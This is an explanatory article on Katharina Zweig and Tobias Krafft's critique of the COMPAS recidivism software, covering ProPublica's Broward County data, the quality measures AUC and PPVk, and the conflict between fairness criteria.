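# Katharina Zweig's critique of COMPAS and other algorithms that predict reoffending

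## What is COMPAS, and what did Zweig and Krafft set out to check?

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial software package that American criminal justice agencies use to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. It was designed in 1998 by Northpointe, which merged with other firms in 2017 to become equivant. That same year, the German computer scientist Katharina Zweig and her student Tobias Krafft began publishing a critique of COMPAS. They argue that it predicts too poorly for use in court and that the quality figure its maker advertises conceals this. They also doubt whether such software should inform decisions about individuals at all. Their test uses public records from a single Florida county, which American journalists gathered and released in 2016.

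COMPAS is an algorithmic decision-making system, or ADM system. In *Fairness und Qualität algorithmischer Entscheidungen*, a 2018 book chapter on the fairness and quality of algorithmic decisions, Zweig and Krafft define an ADM system as software that computes a single value from a series of inputs. The value either assigns a person or thing to a class or places it on a scale. Factories use such systems to pick out faulty parts, but Zweig and Krafft are concerned with the ones that rate people.

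### How COMPAS scores a person

Tim Brennan, then a statistics professor at the University of Colorado, founded Northpointe in 1989 with Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica, reports that Brennan wanted a risk score that improved on an older Canadian one and covered the major theories of why people commit crimes.

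The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 questions. Defendants answer some of them, and the answers to others come from criminal records. One question is "Was one of your parents ever sent to jail or prison?" Another asks how many of the person's friends take drugs illegally. Others ask whether the person agrees with statements such as "A hungry person has a right to steal". None of the questions are about race.

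COMPAS uses the answers to produce results on some two dozen scales. Most measure needs, such as help with housing or drug use, and are used to plan treatment. The dispute is about two others, which predict general recidivism, meaning any new offence, and violent recidivism. Northpointe has said that the violence scale is based on current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, problems with work and education, and a record of breaking conditions. The software multiplies each by a weight, but Northpointe treats the exact calculation as a trade secret.

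The result is a raw score, which means little by itself. Krafft's master's thesis, *Qualitätsmaße binärer Klassifikatoren im Bereich kriminalprognostischer Instrumente der vierten Generation* (2017), explains how Northpointe converts it into a score from 1 to 10. The company sorted a norm group of 7,381 offenders, about half of them on probation, by raw score and divided the list into ten equal parts. A new person receives the number of the part into which their raw score falls. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Because the score is a rank, an 8 means that the person scored higher than roughly 70 percent of the norm group, not that they have an 80 percent chance of reoffending.

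### Why reformers wanted such scores

Algorithms that predict reoffending first appealed as a way to reduce the prison population. When Krafft wrote, the United States had about a twentieth of the world's population but a fifth of its prisoners, about 2.15 million people, and states were struggling to pay for them. A reliable forecast would let judges keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Supporters cite Virginia, which began using a risk tool (not COMPAS) in sentencing non-violent offenders in 2002. ProPublica reports that in 2014 judges using it sent nearly half of those defendants to alternatives to prison.

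A second reason was the prospect of a system without latent racism, at little extra cost. In her book for general readers, *Ein Algorithmus hat kein Taktgefühl*, Zweig (2019) puts the risk of imprisonment for Black Americans at about six times that for white Americans.

A distrust of human judgment lay behind both, and some of it went back decades. In 1966 a legal ruling forced New York to stop holding Johnnie Baxstrom and 967 other people whom experts had considered dangerous. According to Krafft, only 14.2 percent of them offended again within four years, and about 2.5 percent committed serious violence. Zweig and Krafft also cite a more recent study of parole hearings, which concluded that judges took fewer risks as the day went on but became more willing to take them after lunch. Other scholars have disputed that conclusion, but the study became a standard argument for replacing intuition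 with data.

Civil rights campaigners also made this argument. In 2011 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) called for careful data analysis to identify which offenders were really dangerous. By 2019 it opposed such analysis. Krafft (2019) puts the two positions side by side in the workshop slides *Was kann „Künstliche Intelligenz“ (KI)*.

### From treatment plans to sentences

Probation and parole departments were the first to use risk tools, which helped them choose supervision and treatment. Some states also use them to give scarce therapy places to the people at highest risk. Before sentencing, however, a high score becomes a reason to refuse probation. Brennan had not planned for this use. "I wanted to stay away from the courts," he testified in one appeal, though he said he had gradually softened on the point.

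The leading case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and admitted only to fleeing an officer and taking a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales (general, violent and pretrial). The trial judge cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, in ruling out probation, and imposed six years of confinement and five of supervision. Loomis objected that he could not check the software's accuracy because its formula was secret, that he had a right to an individual sentence, and that the software took his gender into account.

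The justices upheld the sentence. A judge may consider a COMPAS score if other, independent factors support the decision. The score must not determine how severe the sentence is, and judges should explain that it is only one factor among many, according to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016). equivant, which makes COMPAS, took the ruling as an endorsement and gave its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* the subtitle "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing".

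Loomis is weak evidence that scores lengthen sentences, since the trial judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. The case of Paul Zilly, which ProPublica also reports, is stronger evidence. Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecution had recommended a year in county jail. The judge saw a high score for violence and gave him two years in state prison. On appeal, the judge cut the sentence by six months, to 18 months, and said he would probably have given that in the first place without COMPAS.

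Wisconsin still uses COMPAS. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Reentry Programs and Initiatives*, a web page online in June 2025, names it as the department's tool for setting levels of supervision and drawing up case plans. The evidence for Michigan and New York is older and doesn't establish that either state uses it in 2026. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) covers its use in the reports that judges receive before sentencing, and New York had brought it to nearly all its probation departments by 2010.

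The test data come from Broward County in Florida, where the sheriff's office adopted COMPAS in 2008 to relieve an overcrowded jail. Judges there saw the scores when they decided whom to release before trial, but the county did not use them in sentencing. *Wie Gesellschaft algorithmischen Entscheidungen auf den Zahn fühlen kann*, a second 2018 chapter by Krafft and Zweig, describes COMPAS as a tool for classifying convicted offenders. That description fits Wisconsin, but most of the people in the Broward data were still awaiting trial when COMPAS scored them.

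### ProPublica's test and the four outcomes

Few outsiders had checked tools like this before 2016. Two researchers who reviewed 19 of them in 2013 found that most had been validated in only one or two studies, often by the people who developed them. ProPublica's reporters therefore ran their own test. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They then matched names and birth dates to the county's criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that 3.75 percent of the matches were wrong in a random sample of 400 cases. The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, leaving out traffic tickets and some other minor violations.

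Two people from the records show the two ways a prediction can fail. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter, and COMPAS gave her a risk score of 8. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted tools and had previously served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. He got a 3. Two years later, Borden faced no new charges, while Prater was in prison for another theft. Borden is a false positive, a person predicted to reoffend who does not, and Prater is a false negative, a person predicted not to reoffend who does.

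Single cases prove nothing about how often each error happens. For that the reporters took 7,214 people with two years of records and counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending:

| | Did not reoffend | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score | 1,282 false positives | 2,035 true positives |
| Low score | 2,681 true negatives | 1,216 false negatives |
| Total | 3,963 | 3,251 |

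The base rate is the share of all people assessed who go on to reoffend, here 3,251 out of 7,214, or 45 percent. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who had been predicted to reoffend, here 1,282 out of 3,963, or 32 percent.

The base rate depends on which people and which offences are counted, so anyone who redoes these calculations has to specify both. Krafft extracted data on 11,777 people from the same published files and found that 4,262 had reoffended, which is 36 percent rather than 45. He notes that this is close to the 34 percent in a large study that Northpointe cites. For violent offences, his base rate was 8.7 percent.

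The finding that made COMPAS famous came from splitting the table by race. Among Black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 of 1,795 had a medium or high score, a false positive rate of 45 percent. Among white defendants who did not reoffend, it was 349 of 1,488, or 23 percent. White reoffenders were more likely to have a low score, at 48 percent against 28 percent of Black reoffenders. The gap in false positives remained when ProPublica counted only high scores as a warning, with Black defendants three times as likely as white ones to get a false alarm. Northpointe rejected the analysis and argued that fairness should be measured differently.

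ProPublica also reported that 61 percent of the people COMPAS predicted would reoffend did so, and only 20 percent of those it predicted would commit a violent crime did. The formula stayed secret, but ProPublica put its data online, so anyone could compare the scores with what people later did.

### Testing a secret system from outside

Zweig heads the Algorithm Accountability Lab at the Technical University of Kaiserslautern and co-founded AlgorithmWatch, a German group that scrutinises automated decisions. She trained in biochemistry and bioinformatics before she began studying how software affects society. She has also used ProPublica's material in her talks. In *HAL übernehmen Sie!* (Zweig 2018), her slides for a meeting on legal technology, she introduces Brisha and Vernon and asks the audience which of them will reoffend.

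Zweig and Krafft use black-box analysis, an approach they take from the researcher Nicholas Diakopoulos, who was also the second examiner of Krafft's thesis. The investigator looks at what goes into a system and what comes out, and draws conclusions about how it works and how good it is. For COMPAS, the investigator needs the scores and classes of a large group of people and a record of who reoffended, but not the source code.

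Krafft and Zweig see an advantage in testing a system without publishing its code, since publication can do harm. After Google published its PageRank method for ordering search results in 1998, website owners learned to manipulate the rankings. But outside tests can check a system's answers directly only where the right answer eventually becomes known, as it does when records show whether a person was arrested again. Nobody can say what the one correct list of search results would have been. Krafft and Zweig also think that outside tests are not enough for systems the state pays for, and that the quality of these systems should have to be proven before anyone uses them.

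A black-box test is also only as reliable as its record of outcomes. In his thesis, Krafft says he could not tell exactly how the sheriff's office had defined recidivism, or whether everyone in the data had been free for two years. He also stresses that he tested one algorithm on one local dataset. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, because some offenders are never caught and some people who are arrested have done nothing.

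In the thesis, dated 12 May 2017, Krafft examined whether the AUC, the quality measure that Northpointe advertises, suits the decision a judge has to make. It won a student prize from FIfF, a German association of computer scientists. The two chapters followed in 2018 in *(Un)berechenbar?*, a collection on algorithms in state and society. One retells the argument about quality for a wider public, and the other discusses the fairness dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe. Also in 2018, Zweig and Krafft wrote an article with the political scientist Georg Wenzelburger on whether such systems are compatible with democratic accountability. In her 2019 book, which appeared in English as *Awkward Intelligence*, Zweig starts with the COMPAS results and then asks whether there are decisions about people that algorithms should never make.

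Zweig and Krafft, two computer scientists in Kaiserslautern, spent years on COMPAS, an American product, although German courts used no such software in 2017. Krafft thought that this could change quickly if an American company persuaded the justice system that its tool was efficient and objective, and he wanted the public debate to happen first. Such a company would come with a number to support its claim, as Northpointe did when it vouched for COMPAS with a quality figure of about 70 percent. Krafft wanted to find out what a judge could learn from that figure about the people in the high-risk class.

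## How good are the COMPAS predictions when measured for use in court?

The advertised 70 percent is an AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of reoffenders who score above the cut-off between "will reoffend" and "will not" against the false positive rate, as the cut-off moves through the whole range of scores. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and ranking every reoffender above every non-reoffender gives 1. Krafft lists three of the studies that Northpointe cites for its general recidivism scale, with AUCs of 0.68, 0.70 and 0.71. The largest covered 25,009 people.

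Such a figure shows a judge how often COMPAS puts two people in the right order, but not how many people in the high-risk class go on to reoffend.

### Two applicants or one defendant

Krafft traces the AUC back to signal detection research, in which test subjects had to pick out a signal in noisy recordings. In one kind of experiment, they chose which of two time periods contained the signal, knowing that one of them did. Judges hardly ever face a choice like that, because they would need to have two offenders in front of them and know that exactly one will reoffend.

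Krafft and Zweig compare the AUC to hiring. If two candidates apply for a job that an employer must fill at once, it makes sense to ask how often a tool picks the better one. But defendants come before a judge one at a time, and the judge has to decide whether each shows enough signs of a high risk, which is a decision about a threshold. *Qualitätsmaße algorithmischer Entscheidungssysteme in der Kriminalprognostik*, Krafft's short summary of his thesis, adds that judges probably follow an inner scale and grant probation up to some point on it.

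Their preferred measure, PPVk, is based on the positive predictive value, also called precision, which is the share of people flagged as future reoffenders who do reoffend. This share depends on how many people the tool flags. PPVk therefore treats the k people with the highest scores as flagged, where k is the number of people in the data who really did reoffend. A perfect ranking would put only reoffenders in the top k and score 100 percent. The order of people within the top k or below it does not affect the result.

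### A hundred people in a row

Krafft and Zweig illustrate the difference with 100 people ranked from the highest score to the lowest. Ten of them reoffend, and they stand at places 4, 5, 19, 20, 21, 35, 36, 59, 60 and 66. Each of the ten forms a pair with each of the 90 others, which makes 900 pairs. A pair is in the right order if the reoffender stands higher. The person at place 4 has three non-reoffenders above and therefore 87 below, which gives 87 correct pairs. The rest of the count goes the same way:

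| Places of the reoffenders | Non-reoffenders below each of them | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 | 87 | 174 |
| 19, 20, 21 | 74 | 222 |
| 35, 36 | 61 | 122 |
| 59, 60 | 39 | 78 |
| 66 | 34 | 34 |
| Total | | 630 |

Ordering 630 of 900 pairs correctly gives an AUC of 70 percent. But only two of the ten people at the top of the ranking reoffend, so the PPVk is 20 percent.

The same chapter has a smaller ranking of 30 people, ten of whom reoffend. Again, 70 percent of pairs (140 of 200) are in the right order, but five of the top ten reoffend, so the PPVk is 50 percent. The two groups differ mainly in their base rate, which is a third in the smaller group and a tenth in the larger one. The larger group has nine non-reoffenders for every reoffender. The eight non-reoffenders wrongly ranked in its top ten are only 9 percent of all its non-reoffenders, but they outnumber the reoffenders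 there by four to one.

A formula makes the effect exact. Let b be the base rate, s the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, and f the false positive rate. Then:

precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

An error in ProPublica's data shows, with real scores, how precision depends on the base rate. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, checked when COMPAS had assessed the 7,214 people in the file behind ProPublica's table of errors. The criminal records ended around 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could have two full years of records. ProPublica had left out the non-reoffenders assessed after that date but kept the 998 reoffenders. Without those 998 people, the base rate falls from 45 to 36 percent, and the precision of a medium or high score falls from 61 to 52 percent. The false positive rate stays at exactly 32 percent, COMPAS still flags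 63 percent of reoffenders, and the AUC hardly changes. With a base rate of 8.7 percent and the same two error rates, the formula gives a precision of about 16 percent.

Krafft worked out the highest and lowest PPVk possible for a given AUC and reports gaps of up to 0.75 between the two measures. His extreme case is a tool with an AUC of 0.75, which criminal justice agencies would accept, and a PPVk of zero. Suppose that 20 of 100 people reoffend, and a tool ranks 20 non-reoffenders first, then the 20 reoffenders, then the other 60 people. Each reoffender ranks above 60 of the 80 non-reoffenders, so the AUC is 0.75, but nobody in the top 20 reoffends, so the PPVk is zero. The same arrangement with 10 reoffenders gives an AUC of 0.89, so the gap can be even larger than Krafft reports. No sensible tool would rank people like this, though, and Krafft notes that his formulas give only the range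 of possible values, so he needed data to find where real tools fall within it.

### The results for Broward County

Krafft ranked people in ProPublica's data by their raw COMPAS scores, once for general and once for violent recidivism. The last row of the table shows the average result for a random draw of the same size.

| | General recidivism | Violent recidivism |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 11,777 | 12,526 |
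| Reoffenders (k) | 4,262 | 1,085 |
| Base rate | 36.2% | 8.7% |
| AUC | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Reoffenders among the top k | 2,260 | 220 |
| PPVk | 53.0% | 20.3% |
| False positives | 2,002 | 865 |
| False negatives | 2,002 | 865 |
| Reoffenders in a random group of k people | 1,542 | 94 |

The AUCs for general and violent recidivism are nearly identical and roughly confirm what Northpointe advertises. But the PPVk, the share of reoffenders in the top group, is 53 percent for general recidivism and 20 percent for violence. For violence, the PPVk is about 0.48 lower than the AUC. Given the AUC and the base rate, the PPVk for violence could have been anywhere between 0 and 70 percent, so the COMPAS result is in the bottom third of the possible range. For general recidivism, the possible range is 26 to 79 percent, and the COMPAS result is in the middle.

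False positives and false negatives are equal at this cut-off because each non-reoffender in the top k displaces one reoffender. PPVk is therefore also the share of all reoffenders whom the tool places in the top group. For violence, four out of five people in the top group did not commit a recorded violent offence, and four out of five of those who did were outside it. Among the people outside the top group, 7.6 percent reoffended violently, only slightly fewer than the 8.7 percent among everybody. Krafft concludes that this is no solid basis for a judgment, and it's hard to disagree if the judgment rests on the score alone.

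Krafft's sample of 11,777 is larger than ProPublica's 7,214 people because ProPublica removed more. According to Barenstein, ProPublica started with the 11,757 people assessed before trial, dropped 756 for no apparent reason and another 670 because it could not find their cases, and then applied the faulty two-year rule to the remaining 10,331. Krafft kept everyone for whom he found an identity number, a raw score and an outcome. His total is 20 more than the number of people assessed before trial, so he can't have counted each of them exactly once. COMPAS had assessed 688 of them more than once, and some probably appear twice in his sample.

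Krafft's larger sample avoids ProPublica's surplus of reoffenders but probably counts too few. Someone assessed in December 2014 had been on record for only about 15 months when ProPublica collected the data. If that person was arrested after 20 months, the file still lists them as a non-reoffender. This would lower both the base rate and the PPVk a little. The effect can't be large for general recidivism, because Krafft's base rate of 36.2 percent matches the one Barenstein calculated from the corrected two-year file. There is no such check for violent offences, because the two-year file has the same error there and Barenstein did not correct it.

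### Is guessing only slightly worse?

In the foreword to her 2019 book, Zweig writes that simple guessing that took account of general reoffending rates would have been only slightly worse than COMPAS. The thesis she supervised doesn't support this. A judge who picked 1,085 people at random would find 94 violent reoffenders on average, while COMPAS finds 220, well over twice as many. The proportional gain is smaller for general recidivism, where COMPAS finds 2,260 reoffenders, nearly 50% more than the 1,542 expected from random selection.

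The remark comes close to being right for violence if we count all decisions and not only the people flagged. COMPAS gets 86 percent of all classifications right at Krafft's cut-off, and random guessing with the same number of flags gets 84 percent. But by this standard the best method is to predict that nobody will commit a violent offence, which is right 91 percent of the time and useless to a court. For general recidivism, the remark is wrong even by this count, since COMPAS gets 66 percent right and random guessing gets 54 percent.

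Krafft reports that COMPAS beats chance by 16.8 percentage points for general recidivism and 11.6 for violent recidivism, which he finds disappointing. He also points out that chance is a low bar, since experienced judges presumably do better than that. Whether COMPAS predicts better than judges would have to be tested separately.

### Seventy percent of what?

Zweig also writes that the makers of COMPAS advertise that about 70 percent of its decisions are correct. Krafft and Zweig use the same phrase in their chapter, a few lines before they define the AUC properly. The phrase is wrong because the AUC is calculated over pairs of people, and COMPAS makes no decisions about pairs. The share of correct classifications is a different quantity, which changes with the cut-off. In the example with 100 people, flagging the top ten produces eight false positives and eight false negatives, so 84 percent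 of the classifications are correct, while the AUC is 70 percent.

Confusing the AUC with the percentage of correct classifications is an easy mistake to miss for general recidivism because the two numbers happen to be close. Barenstein finds that 65.8 percent of classifications are correct in the corrected data when medium and high scores count as predictions of reoffending. For violent recidivism, 86 percent are correct, but the AUC is 0.68. The difference matters because Zweig's central complaint is that a quality figure misleads people who don't know what it measures.

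### Who is in the high-risk class?

Krafft and Zweig call the top k people the "high-risk class" and argue that a group with only 20 percent reoffenders should hardly be called that. But Northpointe's high-risk class is everyone who scores 8 to 10, and only 1,403 people, or 19 percent, did so in the two-year file. The top 36 percent must therefore include many people COMPAS rated medium risk.

Krafft calculated the figures for the real class. Of the people who scored 8 to 10 for general recidivism, 57.8 percent reoffended, and of those who scored 8 to 10 for violence, 17.8 percent committed a violent offence. So the substitution makes COMPAS look somewhat worse than it is for general recidivism and somewhat better for violence. The complaint about the name still holds, and the real figure for violence strengthens it.

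In her book, Zweig writes that just over 70 percent of people in the highest risk category reoffended, and that about 25 percent of those in the highest category for violence reoffended violently. She doesn't give the cut-off score for either category. These figures differ from the 53 and 20 percent for the top k partly because a risk category is a different group of people. That doesn't explain the whole difference, because the thesis reports 57.8 and 17.8 percent for scores of 8 to 10.

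The rest probably comes from the choice of file. ProPublica reports that 16 percent of Black and 5 percent of white non-reoffenders in the two-year file had a high score. If the rate for everyone else lies in between, these rates and the group sizes give roughly 400 to 470 false positives among the 1,403 people with high scores. Between 66 and 72 percent of them would then have reoffended, which fits "just over 70". If the figure does come from this file, it includes the surplus reoffenders that Barenstein found and is too high.

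ProPublica's figure of 20 percent for violence covers everyone with a medium or high score, 1,986 people, of whom 389 reoffended violently. It is close to the PPVk but doesn't confirm it, because it is based on a much wider cut-off and a data set with a higher base rate, and the two differences happen to cancel out.

### What speaks for the AUC

Unlike PPVk, the AUC depends on neither the base rate nor a cut-off. Comparing two tools tested in different counties requires such a measure. A tool tested where 45 percent of people reoffend will have a higher precision than the same tool tested where 36 percent do, as the two versions of ProPublica's file show. Krafft himself cites a 1997 article by Andrew Bradley, who judged the AUC one of the best single-number measures of a classifier.

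Measured this way, COMPAS performs about as well as similar tools. Meta-analyses put the average AUC of tools that score risk factors by fixed rules at about 0.72. Sarah Desmarais, who co-wrote the 2013 review of 19 tools, told ProPublica that the tools were "moderate at best" at predicting. Krafft quotes a medical scale on which an AUC below 0.70 is poor and good performance begins at 0.80, while studies in criminal justice accept values from 0.65 to 0.75. He found no reason for the difference. Northpointe's rule of thumb is that 0.70 and above is satisfactory, and the 0.69 from Broward County is just below that.

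PPVk also has weaknesses. Nobody knows k until the follow-up period is over. Krafft and Zweig reply that judges can estimate it from years of statistics, but Krafft concedes in the thesis that hardly any judge could state the reoffending rate for their district. Judges also never see the ranking from which the top k come. And one of the thesis's arguments against the AUC also applies to PPVk. If a tool gave every reoffender a 10 percent risk and everyone else 9 percent, its AUC and PPVk would both be a perfect 1, although the forecasts would be no help to anyone.

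A judge has one defendant with one score and needs to know how often people with that score reoffend, and how often people reoffend in general. Neither of the earlier numbers quite gives this, but both rates can be worked out from the same data. In Krafft's sample, about 18 of every 100 people with a high score for violence went on to commit a recorded violent offence, compared with about 9 of every 100 people overall.

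## Who bears the wrong predictions, and can they be shared out fairly?

A judge who acts on a risk score will sometimes jail a person who would not have reoffended, and sometimes release one who goes on to reoffend. The first error harms the defendant, and the second harms the victim of the new offence. Moving the cut-off score in either direction reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

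Zweig turned this trade-off into an exercise for the AI inquiry commission of the German parliament, the Bundestag. It imagines that a biologist has found two hormones in the blood, "Sanftosan" and "Kriminolin", that largely predict who becomes a criminal. A chart shows the levels of convicted criminals in red and of innocent citizens in green, and the reader draws a straight line that separates the colours as well as possible. The reader then judges a Ms Müller by which side of the line she falls on. No line makes fewer than four errors, but at least three lines make exactly four, so counting errors isn't enough to choose between them.

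Four errors is the best result only if all errors are equally bad. The English jurist William Blackstone preferred letting ten criminals go to imprisoning one innocent person. Zweig attributes the opposite view to Dick Cheney, the former US vice president. The two men would draw very different lines through the same points. Zweig asks whether readers would move their own line if the red points represented terrorists.

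Agencies that use COMPAS choose their own cut-off score, though its risk classes suggest where to put it. In a random sample of 1,440 Broward defendants, 514 of whom reoffended, a judge who jailed everyone with a score of 4 or more would have jailed 577 people who did not reoffend and released 73 who did. At a cut-off of 7, the two errors are nearly equal, with 239 people wrongly jailed and 275 reoffenders released. The total number of errors is lowest at a cut-off of 9. Some critics call the imbalance at 4 a bias against all defendants. They mainly object that a company has built the trade-off between the two errors into its software, where neither judges nor legislators can see it.

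Setting the cut-off at 4 exaggerates the imbalance between false positives and false negatives, because Northpointe counts a 4 as low risk. With the real boundary, between 4 and 5, Barenstein's corrected two-year file has 1,282 false positives and about 840 false negatives. If every medium or high score led to jail, about three people would still be wrongly jailed for every two wrongly released, whereas Blackstone wanted one for every ten.

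### Equal errors or equal meaning

ProPublica's demand was equal false positive rates, which COMPAS fails, with 45 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent for white ones.

Northpointe answered with a different demand, that a score should mean the same for every group. In Zweig and Krafft's example, if 60 percent of all people with a score of 8 reoffend, then 60 percent of the people in each group with that score must do so. COMPAS comes close to this. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) report in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* that among Broward defendants with a score of 7, 60 percent of white and 61 percent of Black defendants reoffended.

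Northpointe called the gap in false positives "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different scores. ProPublica replied that this was true but left out the defendant's side. It quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said a system could be unbiased from the perspective of the person passing sentence but biased from the perspective of the person being sentenced.

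The two demands are easy to confuse, and ProPublica confuses them in its reply. It says that COMPAS misclassified 45 percent of "higher risk" Black defendants, but that figure is the share of Black *non-reoffenders* with a higher score. Of the Black defendants with a higher score, about 37 percent did not reoffend, compared with about 41 percent of the white ones. Both calculations use the same 805 Black and 349 white false positives, but the first divides them by the number of defendants in each group who did not reoffend, and the second by the number in each group with a higher score.

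### Why the two demands collide

Zweig and Krafft show the conflict with two invented groups, here called A and B. Each has 45 reoffenders, but A has 105 members and B has 135. They fill the high-risk class in batches of six people from the same group, five who reoffend and one who does not, so that a high-risk label means the same chance of reoffending in both groups. They stop when about 22 percent of the people left in each group are reoffenders. Group A starts with a higher share of reoffenders, so it takes six batches, while B takes four.

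| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 105 | 135 |
| Base rate | 45 of 105 (42.9%) | 45 of 135 (33.3%) |
| Reoffenders in the high-risk class | 30 of 36 (83.3%) | 20 of 24 (83.3%) |
| Reoffenders in the low-risk class | 15 of 69 (21.7%) | 25 of 111 (22.5%) |
| False positive rate | 6 of 60 (10%) | 4 of 90 (4.4%) |
| Reoffenders missed | 15 of 45 (33%) | 25 of 45 (56%) |

A non-reoffender in A is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in B. The chapter compares A's 60 percent share of the false positives with its 44 percent share of the population. Equal false positive rates would instead require A to supply 40 percent of the false positives, matching its share of the non-reoffenders, but the conflict appears with either comparison.

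The general reason fits in one formula. Let b be a group's base rate, and let p and q be the reoffending rates in the high-risk and low-risk classes, which must be the same for every group if the classes are to have equal meaning. Since b is an average of p and q, weighted by the size of the two classes, the share of the group in the high-risk class has to be (b − q) / (p − q). A fraction 1 − p of those people do not reoffend. Dividing them by all the group's non-reoffenders, 1 − b, gives the false positive rate:

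FPR = (b − q)(1 − p) / ((p − q)(1 − b))

A higher base rate makes b − q larger and 1 − b smaller, so the false positive rate rises. If one group's base rate is as low as q, none of its members are classed as high-risk, and all the false positives are in the other group.

### Two ways out, and a costly third

For the general result, Zweig and Krafft rely on *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), which proves a theorem about three conditions. Scores, read as probabilities, must be accurate within each group. The average score of reoffenders must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of non-reoffenders. A method can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. Meeting them approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

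Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves a related result for tools with a cut-off. It allows a high-risk rating to mean the same for both groups, with equal false positive rates, if the tool misses more reoffenders in one group, a possibility Zweig and Krafft don't mention. To achieve this, COMPAS would have to miss about 70 percent of Black reoffenders, up from 28 percent. By ProPublica's counts, nearly half of the Black defendants rated low risk would then reoffend, compared with 29 percent of the white ones, so a low score would no longer mean the same for both groups. Chouldechova thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let the meaning of a high score differ between groups, for instance by giving them different cut-offs.

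She also calculates how the gap affects people if a high score brings a harsher penalty. Suppose everyone with a medium or high score serves 12 months and everyone else goes free. With ProPublica's error rates, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve 5.4 months on average, and white defendants who would not have reoffended would serve 2.8. If a high score brings help instead, as it did when agencies first used such tools to plan treatment, a false positive may even benefit the person.

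### Who should choose?

Zweig and Krafft conclude that society has to decide which kind of fairness matters more, or how to weigh them, and that a small team of computer scientists shouldn't settle this alone. Human judges face the same conflict, and Zweig and Krafft find it interesting that nobody discovered it earlier. Kleinberg and colleagues had already said that their result applies to human decisions too, but they deliberately made no recommendation. In *COMPAS*, a German-language review of the debate, Räz (2022) found that there was still no consensus on which criterion is the fair one.

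Zweig and Krafft's most distinctive suggestion is to use several systems side by side, each built by a different team. They argue that a system can be judged by only one quality measure at a time during training, so several systems would better reflect the range of opinions. This would at least show a judge where the answer depends on the designers' choices. But if two systems disagree about a defendant, the judge needs a rule for combining them, and the theorem applies to that rule too. In their chapter, they also draw the more radical conclusion that conflicting measures are a sign that a situation does not suit such software at all.

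### Are unequal errors a sign of bias?

Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that unequal false positive rates don't by themselves show discrimination. In their version of the data, 52 percent of Black and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, if a given score means the same for both groups, their false positive rates must differ. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) generalizes the point: a higher false positive rate can mean either that a group faces a lower cut-off, which would be discrimination, or simply that it has a higher base rate.

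Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, found that a model using only a defendant's age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. Young people reoffend more often, and the Black defendants in the Broward data are younger on average. The problem also arises between men and women. According to *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical case against equal false positive rates, base rates differ far more between men and women than between any racial groups.

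Corbett-Davies and colleagues also defend equal meaning. They argue that closing the gap by giving white defendants higher scores than equally risky Black defendants would violate equal treatment. That is a strong objection to adjusting the scores, but as they acknowledge, it doesn't justify what courts do with them. Because the errors fall more heavily on Black defendants, they see a duty to look for other policies, such as replacing money bail with electronic monitoring, which would send fewer people to jail because of a wrong prediction.

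### Arrests are not offences

All these base rates count arrests. Zweig and Krafft write that it doesn't matter why the rates differ between groups. That is true for the arithmetic, but the reason matters a great deal when choosing between the two demands. If police catch Black offenders more often than white ones, a score that corresponds to the same chance of arrest in both groups corresponds to different chances of reoffending. Zweig's exercise for the Bundestag does raise this problem by adding points for criminals nobody has caught and for innocent people in prison.

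Many offenders escape arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015. For fairness, it matters whether the chance of escape differs by race. The evidence that it does varies with the offence, and is strong for drugs. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite surveys in which white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, though Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) cites research which found that police in Seattle arrested Black people delivering drugs at a higher rate than white people doing the same, because of where police concentrated their resources.

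The evidence on violent crime is less clear. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) notes that the racial make-up of violent offenders is roughly the same in victims' reports as in arrest records. But it also finds that the likelihood of arrest for a violent crime varies with the offender's race.

Fogliato and colleagues used ProPublica's data to test whether the disparities in COMPAS's errors would shrink if Black and white defendants actually reoffended equally often. They assumed that the records were right about Black defendants but missed reoffending by 12 percent of all white defendants, which would make the true rates equal. Under most assumptions about how COMPAS had scored these hidden reoffenders, the disparities grew.

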